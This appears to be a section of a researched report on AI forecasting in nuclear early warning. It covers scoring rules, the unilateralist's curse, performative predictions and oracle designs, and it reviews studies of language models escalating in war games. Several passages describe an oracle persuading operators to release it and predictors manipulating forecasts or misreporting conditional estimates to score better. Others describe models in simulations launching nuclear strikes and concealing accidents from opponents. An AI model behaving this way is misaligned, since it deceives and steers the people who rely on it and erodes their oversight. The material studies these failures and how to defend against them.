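### What success on ordinary questions shows

There is much better evidence on how well AI forecasts frequent events, such as elections and releases of economic figures. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and answering 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25.

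*Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on testing AI forecasters, reviews the early results. In a live tournament, GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50 per cent to every question. In a later experiment, the combined forecasts of twelve language models were about as accurate over three months as those of a crowd of 925 people. On ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions where lower scores are better, leading models in 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see crowd forecasts on some questions. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096.

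*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a system combining a language model with extensive searching closed this gap. The system's accuracy on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, though the paper also calls the benchmark relatively easy. More capable models have appeared since and may well do better.

These results are impressive, but the Brier score barely reflects the errors that matter most here. If the true chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 and a program always forecasts 1 in 100, this hundredfold error adds only about 0.0001 to its average score. The gap between the 2024 models and the superforecasters was more than 200 times as large. Yet in the satellite example, the same error in the base rate raised the calculated probability that an alarm was genuine from 9 to 91 per cent. A program could therefore top the rankings on ordinary questions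 while making an error about rare catastrophes that would lead a president to launch.

### When any one of several actors can go ahead

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a mistake by any one of them could start a nuclear war. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of acting wrongly in some situation, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies this problem in general, for actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step without the others' agreement. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide that this is too risky, but the last thinks the benefits outweigh the risks and goes ahead. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. If everyone acts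 on their own judgment, harmful steps will happen too often.

The curse can arise even when everyone has good motives and unbiased judgment. The group's average estimate may be accurate, but the most optimistic person decides, and that person has probably overestimated the step's benefits. If *N* actors each have probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. In one of the paper's examples, the step does harm equal to the typical error in people's estimates. A lone actor would wrongly take it about 16 per cent of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one would is about 50 per cent.

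Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the actors could share their information, vote and accept the result, or each demand stronger evidence before acting. In their model, each actor's threshold should rise with the number of actors. Nuclear rivals are unlikely to let each other vote on a strike, but each could raise its own threshold without communicating with the others.

The model fits nuclear powers imperfectly. They do not act for the common good, though this does not affect the 8.6 per cent figure, which depends only on how often they err and on their errors being independent. If all nine governments relied on the same forecasting software, their mistakes would tend to coincide. The chance that at least one acts wrongly would then fall towards 1 per cent, but any mistake might be made by all nine at once.

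*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, raises another objection, that historically people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good. It cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is reasonable for science and whistleblowing, where others can often correct a mistake later, but it has little force for a nuclear strike.

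The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Suppose three officials must all approve a response to a real attack, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is about 14 per cent. The resulting delay may do little harm to a country whose forces can survive the attack, but it could be a serious weakness for a country that cannot retaliate afterwards, and that country's leaders will have a reason to remove the veto.

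### The case for better warning

Governments still have good reason to improve their warning systems, because existing systems make errors too, and worse information does not reliably make leaders more cautious. In the satellite example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would raise the probability that a single alarm is genuine from 9 to about 50 per cent. There would also be far fewer alarms. The United States had between 43 and 255 first-level missile alerts a year from 1977 to 1983, according to Barrett and colleagues, and something could have gone wrong each time.

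A reliable system is also valuable when it detects nothing. Suppose that in a crisis there is a 1 in 100 chance that an attack is under way. If satellites that detect 99 per cent of attacks detect nothing, that chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. Leaders who trust their sensors have a good reason to stay calm, even if the political news is terrible. Reducing missed detections matters because a government that fears an undetected attack may feel it has to act on rumours.

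The specialists whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed often cited better warning as a benefit of new technology. They thought more sensors, and software that combines their data, could reduce uncertainty in a crisis and give more opportunities to step back from it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, argues that AI could compare new sensor readings with records of earlier launches. He accepts that AI could cause a false alarm, but thinks this risk is "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated system. His judgment is informed, but he gives no test results to support it.

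The greatest benefit may be more time to check whether an alert is false. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time operators take to resolve a first-level alert follows an exponential distribution, with an average of a few minutes, most likely about 3.5. With an average of 3.5 minutes, the share of alerts still unresolved after *w* minutes is *e*^(−*w*/3.5), which is 24 per cent after five minutes and 6 per cent after ten. In their model, if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the longer flight times would cut the median annual risk of a mistaken launch from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. AI that identified a false alarm five minutes sooner could have a similar effect, provided that leaders did not also move their decision forward.

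Reducing false alarms may help less than one would expect. When Barrett and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate in their model, the risk of war fell by a smaller proportion. This was mainly a statistical effect, because fewer past alarms that officials had safely dismissed meant less evidence that they would dismiss the next one. But real officers could also become less likely to dismiss an alarm if false ones were rare. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellites partly because they were new, and an officer whose system had been right for twenty years might not have doubted it.

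The risk from false alarms is their number multiplied by the chance that leaders act on each one. A system that halves false alarms therefore reduces this risk only if leaders are less than twice as likely to act on those that remain. Governments should be able to study this in exercises by checking whether officers who use the system still question it when it is wrong.

The gains also depend on the models making independent errors. Shaw and colleagues suggest that several AI models could vote on whether a warning is real. If three models each have an independent 1 per cent false-alarm rate, a majority will wrongly report an attack only about 0.03 per cent of the time. If all three were trained on the same synthetic attacks and used the same sensors, the rate could stay close to 1 per cent, yet a unanimous vote would make the warning look much stronger.

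Better forecasting is most likely to be worth the danger when it prompts actions that are easy to reverse, such as checking a sensor, calling a rival government or moving leaders to safety. A false forecast then does limited harm, and a correct one can gain hours or days. The case is much weaker if the forecast lowers the evidence required for a launch, since nobody can check its accuracy on real attacks. It is also weaker if the same technology threatens the other side's ability to retaliate. Software that reduces American false alarms would be a clear improvement, but if it also helped the United States find Russian submarines, Russia would have a reason to launch on less evidence, even though its own warning system had not improved.

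## Can a system that only predicts still steer events?

An obvious way to make a powerful AI system safer is to let it only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an *oracle*, and Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea in a 2012 paper. During a crisis, an oracle could estimate the chance of a Russian launch, but it could not send bombers into the air or send an order to a submarine.

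A system that only predicts can still influence events, because people act on its answers. According to *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that isolating an oracle offers little protection if its aims conflict with those of its users. One reason, given in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), is that a sufficiently skilled oracle might persuade its operators to give it more control. The paper mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle tried to talk another person into releasing it, and succeeded surprisingly often.

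That scenario requires an oracle that seeks control. A more immediate problem for a system that warns of catastrophes is the effect of its forecasts.

### How a forecast changes the event

Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it changes the probability of the event it describes. The best-known kind is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) gives credit scoring as an example. A low score makes loans more expensive, which makes the borrower more likely to default. The KGB's VRYAN may have been part of a similar loop, but the evidence from schools is better. In an experiment published in 1968, researchers told teachers that a test had identified pupils who were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. The researchers had actually picked these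 pupils, about a fifth of the children, at random. Eight months later, the pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than their classmates', although later reviewers warned against overstating the effect.

A forecast has such effects only if somebody treats it as credible. King and Mertens list several reasons for this that are unrelated to the evidence, such as the forecaster's reputation, the lack of any other forecast, or a procedure that requires staff to use the forecast. All three could easily apply in a warning centre.

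Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to correct because they produce no visible error. If a system forecasts war and the forecast prompts both sides to mobilise, which then leads to war, the system's accuracy record improves.

Forecasts of disaster often lead people to prevent it. For example, a town warned of a flood may raise its dykes and keep the water out. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want this result when they ask an oracle about future risks. But a system rewarded only for accuracy would not be rewarded for such a warning, because the flood it predicted didn't happen.

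A forecast is *self-consistent*, or a fixed point, if it is still correct after people have heard it and reacted. There may be one such forecast, several or none. If the probability of the event changes smoothly with the forecast, at least one must exist. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case with none, in which a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. For these patients, any forecast above 70 per cent is far too high because it leads to extra care, and any other forecast is too low.

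A system that chose its forecast to minimise its expected error would announce exactly 70 per cent. The patients would then get no extra care, and the forecast would be wrong by only 20 percentage points. Announcing a slightly higher figure would save many of them, but the forecast would be wrong by about 50 points.

### How rewarding accuracy can favour war

The same incentive could operate in a nuclear crisis. Suppose that if the oracle announces a probability of war below 0.5, both governments keep talking and the actual probability is 0.10. If it announces 0.5 or above, one government mobilises, the other follows, and the probability rises to 0.97. Both 0.10 and 0.97 are self-consistent forecasts, because each would be correct if the oracle announced it.

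Now suppose the oracle's developers score it by squared error, the measure behind the Brier score. If the oracle announces a correct probability *q*, its expected loss is:

*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for the forecast of 0.10, and 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.029, for the forecast of 0.97. A system that minimised expected loss and accounted for its own influence would therefore announce 0.97 and bring about the war. It would do so without any hostility, because a near-certain war is easier to predict than a peace with a 10% chance of breaking down.

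The result would change if mobilisation raised the probability of war to only 0.80, because the loss would then be 0.16 and the system would announce 0.10 instead. In this example, the alarming forecast scores better only if it makes war more certain than the calm forecast makes peace. The system would therefore have an incentive to forecast calm in quiet times, when the chance of war is tiny. This incentive becomes dangerous in a crisis, when peace is already in doubt.

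The argument also assumes that the system models its own influence on events, that its training rewards it for the results of that influence, and that people react as described. If all three hold, the arithmetic is certain, but we can only conjecture that a real forecasting system would meet the first two.

Developers could meet them without intending to. Rubi Hudson suggests several ways this could happen, including a system that searches possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, and competition in which the systems with the best records survive. Training only on historical data does not rule this out. Hudson and Johannes Treutlein argue in a post on the Alignment Forum that such data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome. The data therefore cannot determine whether the system, once in use, will predict what would happen without its forecast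 or what will happen when people hear it.

A system could reach the war forecast even without an incentive to cause war. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) discusses training that repeatedly fits each new forecast to the outcomes that followed the last one. This procedure never compares one self-consistent forecast with another, which the paper considers a possible safety advantage. But the final forecast can depend on the first. In the war example, training would settle at 0.10 if the first forecast was below 0.5 and at 0.97 otherwise, so a first forecast that was mistakenly high could make war likely.

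### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

A *proper scoring rule*, such as squared error, is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. This is guaranteed only if the forecast cannot affect the event.

For example, suppose the probability of war after a forecast *p* is 0.1 + 0.6*p*. The only forecast that matches the probability it produces is 0.25, because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25. Its expected loss is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the system announces 0 instead, the probability of war is 0.10 and the expected loss is 0.10. The scoring therefore rewards the system for announcing that war is impossible when the true chance is one in ten.

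Here the false forecast also makes war less likely, though a government that relied on it would be badly misinformed. If the probability of war after a forecast of *p* were instead 0.3 + 0.6*p*, the system would score best by announcing that war was certain. The actual probability would then be 0.90, compared with 0.75 under the self-consistent forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability.

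Oesterheld and colleagues get more encouraging results when there are only two possible outcomes, such as war and no war. If a small change in the forecast can cause only a limited change in the probability, a scoring rule can be designed so that the best-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as desired. But they prove that any rule this accurate must penalize errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A human expert paid under such a rule could have millions of dollars at stake near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. An AI system trained this way might predict poorly wherever the penalties were small.

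The theorem does not cover the first war example, where an arbitrarily small change in the forecast around 0.5 raises the probability of war by 87 percentage points. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, these special rules still favour either the highest or the lowest.

Even this remedy fails when a forecast covers three or more outcomes. A government, for example, would probably want separate probabilities for peace, a conventional war and a nuclear war. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors in such a forecast, even if its influence is limited. When the influence is small, the possible error grows at least in proportion to it.

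They also ran simulations to estimate the size of the errors. They generated 1,000 random reactions to forecasts with five possible outcomes and, for each reaction, found the forecast with the best expected squared-error score. In the 948 runs that finished within the time limit, the average distance between this forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100, equivalent to moving about 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Its average distance from the self-consistent forecast was 0.152. These results suggest that the errors can be substantial, but they come from toy models with simple linear reactions, so we can't use them to estimate the errors in a real crisis.

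### Scoring only the answers that nobody sees

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone, and an automated checker later scores it against what happened. Otherwise, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before people read its answer, so it has nothing to gain by influencing them.

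Under these assumptions, the best-scoring answer provably describes what would happen if nobody saw it. In the first war example, if silence leads to the same calm reaction as a low forecast, the oracle's forecast would be 0.10, which would be correct. If the probability of war is instead 0.1 + 0.6*p* after people see a forecast of *p*, and 0.10 if nobody sees one, the forecast would again be 0.10, but seeing it would raise the probability to 0.16. The design avoids steering people towards a more predictable war but loses some accuracy.

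Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this loss of accuracy in a small experiment. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could see a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. If a company would have made a profit of 6 without a forecast, showing people a prediction of 6 raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero only when nobody saw its forecasts.

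In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that a forecast made on the premise that nobody will read it describes the wrong world, since anyone who reads it knows the premise is false. This seems right, although such a forecast may still be better than one that brings about a war.

The practical difficulties are greater for catastrophes than for company profits. A government would have to leave some real warnings unread and wait to see whether disaster struck. The checker would also have almost no nuclear attacks to score the forecasts against. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design that makes the erasures only inside the system's planning model, so no real warnings have to be hidden, but the answers then depend on how good that model is.

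A second oracle can also defeat the design. If officials respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first will predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other's. If each predicts the effects of the other's forecast, the forecasts can still be self-fulfilling. Rival governments with similar warning systems could face the same problem.

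Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal is a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. This leaves little room for a persuasive message but does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts. In the war example, a one-bit answer about whether the probability is above or below 0.5 is enough to start the war.

### Forecasting the result of each action

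Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The oracle might give the chance of war if the government mobilises and the chance if it negotiates. The blog essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends such conditional forecasts because they let experts warn that inaction will lead to disaster while also predicting that action will prevent it. In the hospital, the oracle could report a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. Both figures would be correct, and the doctors would know to provide the extra care.

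However, the forecasts can influence which action people choose. Hudson explains this with an example from the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, adapted here to a crisis. Suppose the chance of peace is 50 per cent if the government negotiates and 25 per cent if it mobilises. An honest oracle would report both figures, and the government would negotiate. Under logarithmic scoring, another proper rule, the oracle's expected score would be about −0.69, where higher is better.

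If the oracle instead claimed that negotiation had only a 20 per cent chance of success, the government would mobilise. The oracle's forecast for mobilisation would be correct, and its expected score would rise to about −0.56, because the outcome of mobilising is easier to predict. Nobody would discover that the forecast about negotiation was false, because the government would not have tried negotiating. Othman and Sandholm proved that when the decision-maker simply picks the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can always give a single forecaster the right incentive.

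Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two, each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's, so the scores always add up to zero. Steering the government towards a predictable action no longer helps a forecaster, because the other gains just as much from the easier question. If both systems wrongly gave negotiation a 20 per cent chance of success, either could gain by reporting the true chance of 50 per cent, because the government would then negotiate and the honest system would score higher than the other.

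Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this scheme, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the rejected actions may be somewhat inaccurate. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In practice, two systems with similar training might make the same mistake, and the scoring would not expose it.

The experiments are encouraging but small. Hudson created an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and built in a reward for influencing the user's choice. Under ordinary training, the model became more accurate about the actions the user chose but less accurate about the full set, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, accuracy and the user's results both kept improving. It also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. The experiments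 show that competitive scoring can work when the incentive to manipulate exists, but they are not evidence that the incentive arises by itself.

Conditional forecasts also have to specify the action in enough detail. "Mobilise" could mean calling up reservists or loading nuclear weapons onto bombers, and a forecast could still influence which of these a government chose. Even after the government has chosen an action, the forecast can affect events if an enemy reads it and reacts.

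### Reporting a range

Heitzig accepts the influence, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answer. He is more concerned that a capable system might learn to pursue hidden goals by choosing among several self-consistent forecasts. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities according to a fixed rule that leaves it nothing to choose.

For a simple question such as the chance of war, the set of probabilities the oracle reports can be a range. If readers settle on one number or a narrower range within it, the probability of war that results must still lie inside the original range. The oracle reports the smallest range that meets this condition and includes the probability of war if it gave no answer.

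Suppose the probability of war is 0.10 if the oracle says nothing and 0.1 + 0.6*p* if it announces a probability *p*. Announcing 0.10 would raise the probability to 0.16, announcing 0.16 would raise it to 0.196, and announcing 0.196 would raise it to about 0.218. The sequence approaches 0.25, so the oracle reports a range from 0.10 to 0.25. If people settle on any single number in this range, the probability of war will be between 0.16 and 0.25. If they ignore the answer, it will be 0.10.

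Heitzig proves that the answer is always a range from the baseline to the forecast where the sequence settles, provided three conditions hold. The probability of the event must change without jumps as the forecast changes, it must never fall when the forecast rises, and the reaction to an announced range must lie within the reactions that the individual numbers in it would provoke. The last condition could easily fail in a crisis, for example if leaders found a range more frightening than any single probability in it.

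The rule can also hide a danger. In the first war example, the smallest answer is only 0.10, assuming the probability is also 0.10 when the oracle is silent, so people would never learn that a forecast of 0.97 could make itself true. Heitzig offers a broader version that includes every self-consistent forecast, but its answer here would range from 0.10 to 0.97, which is little help to a president. He leaves open which version is better.

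A harder problem is that the oracle must estimate how people would react to many possible answers, although they will hear only one. Heitzig lists this as an open question too. His general results are mathematical and his numerical examples are invented. Experiments would be needed to show whether real leaders react well to a range, since a president who hears "10 to 25 per cent" may act only on the 25.

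### A predictor without goals of its own

The most ambitious proposal is Scientist AI, which a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is developing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system that explains the world and estimates probabilities but does not pursue goals. The paper suggests that the system could make predictions as if it did not exist or could not affect the world, and that it could serve as a guardrail by checking the actions of other AI systems.

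*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed version of the idea, in which software separates established facts from claims before training. A newspaper report of troop movements would enter the data as "this newspaper reported troop movements", and the system would have to estimate whether the report was true. This should discourage it from simply imitating what people say, including their expressions of ambition or hostility.

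The predictor then learns from a fixed set of data. Its training never rewards it for what happens after people hear its answers, so it has no direct incentive to make the world more predictable. It can still estimate what would happen if it announced a particular forecast. Developers can add later events to the data for a future version, but they must not select a version because its forecasts had desirable effects.

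Separate software, called the scaffold, controls which answers are released. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses between them using written rules that people can audit. A rule to prefer less harm would select 0.10 in the war example. The guardrail also compares the predicted harm from releasing an answer with the harm from withholding it. Announcing 0.97 would multiply the odds of war by about 290, so any sensible limit would block it. The system as a whole would still influence whether there is a war, but people could inspect the reason for its choice. Heitzig proposes using his ranges for this step instead, because they require no judgment about which outcome is preferable.

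The main safety result in the 2026 paper is a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others. *C* measures how much training could increase that share. The researchers prove the inequality under stated assumptions, but they only argue that *C* and *R* are small. They reason that serious harm requires a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, which nothing in the training directly rewards. They have not measured *C* or *R* in a full system. They also specify what the software that separates facts from claims must achieve, but do not provide a finished algorithm.

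This argument only partly applies to nuclear warning. It covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. But a moderate error at the wrong moment could start a nuclear war, and data on nuclear attacks are scarce.

A more basic objection is that users can build an agent around a predictor that has no goals. Suppose a program lists a hundred military moves, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to leave the enemy unable to retaliate, carries out the move with the highest probability, and then repeats the process. The predictor only answers questions, but the combined system pursues military superiority. A more accurate predictor would make that system more effective.

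Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. They want any agency to be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it and the guardrail can block harmful actions. This would help an operator who wants a safe system, but someone with full control of the software could remove the guardrail and keep the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls. Assigning forecasting and action to separate institutions could make the military program harder to assemble, but the predictor's design cannot enforce that separation.

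## Do language models recommend drastic action in simulated crises?

Language models such as GPT and Claude can recommend actions as well as make predictions, so an official could ask one what to do in a crisis. Researchers test this advice in simulated nuclear crises. The models often escalate, and in one set of games they regularly used nuclear weapons. However, the results depend heavily on the rules of the simulation and the wording of the questions.

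### The first war games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight invented nations. Each game used one of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, for all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. Some games began peacefully, and others just after an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons. Some of their written justifications relied on deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

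Those games had no human players for comparison. The same year, in *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they changed their decisions when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

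Elbaum and Panter reply in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that restricting the use of language models in national security is premature, because simple changes make them much less aggressive. They reran the peaceful version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The average score fell by 48 per cent when they lowered the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, from 1 to 0.01. It fell by 57 per cent when they told the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting, and nuclear actions fell from about six across ten games to none.

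These are large effects for such small changes, though they come from one model and ten games per setting. The nations still escalated, but more slowly. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because nobody measured whether the nations achieved their goals. The added instruction was under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800. If so few words can halve the escalation score, a careless or hawkish sentence might raise it just as easily.

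### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) against one another. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely inspired by the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw a description of each action but not the number assigned to it, which was 0 for returning all forces to their starting positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, and 1,000 for an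 attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a warning, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps more extreme. Only the side that had the accident knew that the action was accidental.

The scoring favoured escalation. The side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a big enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, and the mildest action they did choose, returning to the starting positions, made up only 7 per cent of actions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming", but it is less surprising in a game where players win by gaining territory and get no credit for keeping the population alive.

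### What changed under a deadline

Nine games were open-ended, with only a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, usually because it held back while they escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight. It reached level 450 or higher in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

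In one of these games, the two states were competing for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory on turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind when that turn came. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

A deadline here meant that a loss would be final, not that the model had less time to think. The result may be relevant to real crises, because a president who has been told that the country's missiles will be destroyed in fifteen minutes also faces a final loss.

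But the two sets of games differed in more than their deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. Some of the stories were extreme. In one, the leader was told that defeat would end the nation's independence and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 might have escalated in response even without a deadline. However, Payne reports that the model held back in early rounds without an enforced deadline, even when told that survival required striking first. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but he gives no separate figures for this comparison.

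In the scenario closest to a catastrophe forecast, leaders were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In one game, Gemini responded with an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4, the only time in the tournament that any model deliberately chose one. Claude, given much the same warning in another game, noted that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions. There were too few games to say how reliably either model would respond the same way again.

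### What does the 95 per cent count?

The tournament's best-known result is that 95 per cent of the games involved tactical nuclear use. To get this figure, Payne counted the games in which at least one side reached level 450 or higher, which was 20 of the 21. But two of the levels above 450 are threats. At 850 a leader targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 the leader prepares a strategic strike and gives a last warning. A game in which a leader made one of these threats but nobody used a nuclear weapon would still count towards the 95 per cent.

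Payne mentions that models made such threats before any nuclear use on three occasions. If these were three separate games in which nobody used a weapon later, the share with actual nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81 per cent. The headline may therefore be somewhat too high, but nuclear use was clearly common. (Payne also gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, which is easy to confuse with the first figure.)

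The rates for each model have the same problem. They are shares of the 14 times that each model led a state:

| Model | Tactical use or higher (450+) | Strategic threat or higher (850+) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest rate of strategic nuclear war, but it never chose to start one. It reached that level twice, both times because the simulation's accident rule turned a lesser action into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. It had chosen a final warning in one case and, in the other, a campaign of several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A limited nuclear strike is dangerous partly because the leader who orders it may not be able to prevent escalation.

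Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The program told the affected model what had happened and invited it to consider telling its opponent, but no model did. The opponents took the accidental moves as deliberate aggression.

The models were also poor at forecasting the moves that mattered most. Claude's forecasts of its opponents' actions were the most accurate, with an average error of 85 points. But between 6 and 11 per cent of each model's forecasts were at least 200 points too low, and some of these misses decided the game. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a strategic strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat. On that turn GPT-5.2 issued its final warning, which an accident turned into all-out war. An AI forecaster can have a good average error, or a good Brier score, and still make errors that would be catastrophic.

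The models may have just been playing the parts Payne wrote for them. He described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and Gemini's statements about its own unpredictability sound a lot like that description. Payne replies that every model played both leaders, and that the differences between the models persisted whichever side they were on. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave outside the role of an embattled Cold War leader. Payne also says that 21 games are too few to be confident in every finding.

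### Asking for a single recommendation

An official would be more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it lead the country. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested models in this advisory role more directly. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, told eight models that they were advisers on nuclear decisions. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. They varied the country asking for advice and added sentences to the scenarios, producing 9,514 different prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

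In one scenario, China has destroyed half of America's nuclear weapons in conventional strikes. The United States can avoid escalation, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them. Every escalation scenario offered these five types of option in a random order.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their escalation responses. ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest rate, and GLM, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Claude never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 2 per cent of its responses.

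It is hard to say whether these rates are too high, because the scenarios have no correct answers and no human experts answered the same questions. If China had destroyed half of the American arsenal, many human strategists might also recommend a nuclear threat. The models were at least more cautious than a program that picked options at random, which would choose a nuclear one 40 per cent of the time.

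A model's caution on one subject also did not reliably predict its advice on others. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it recommended against cooperating on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

### The same question, a different answer

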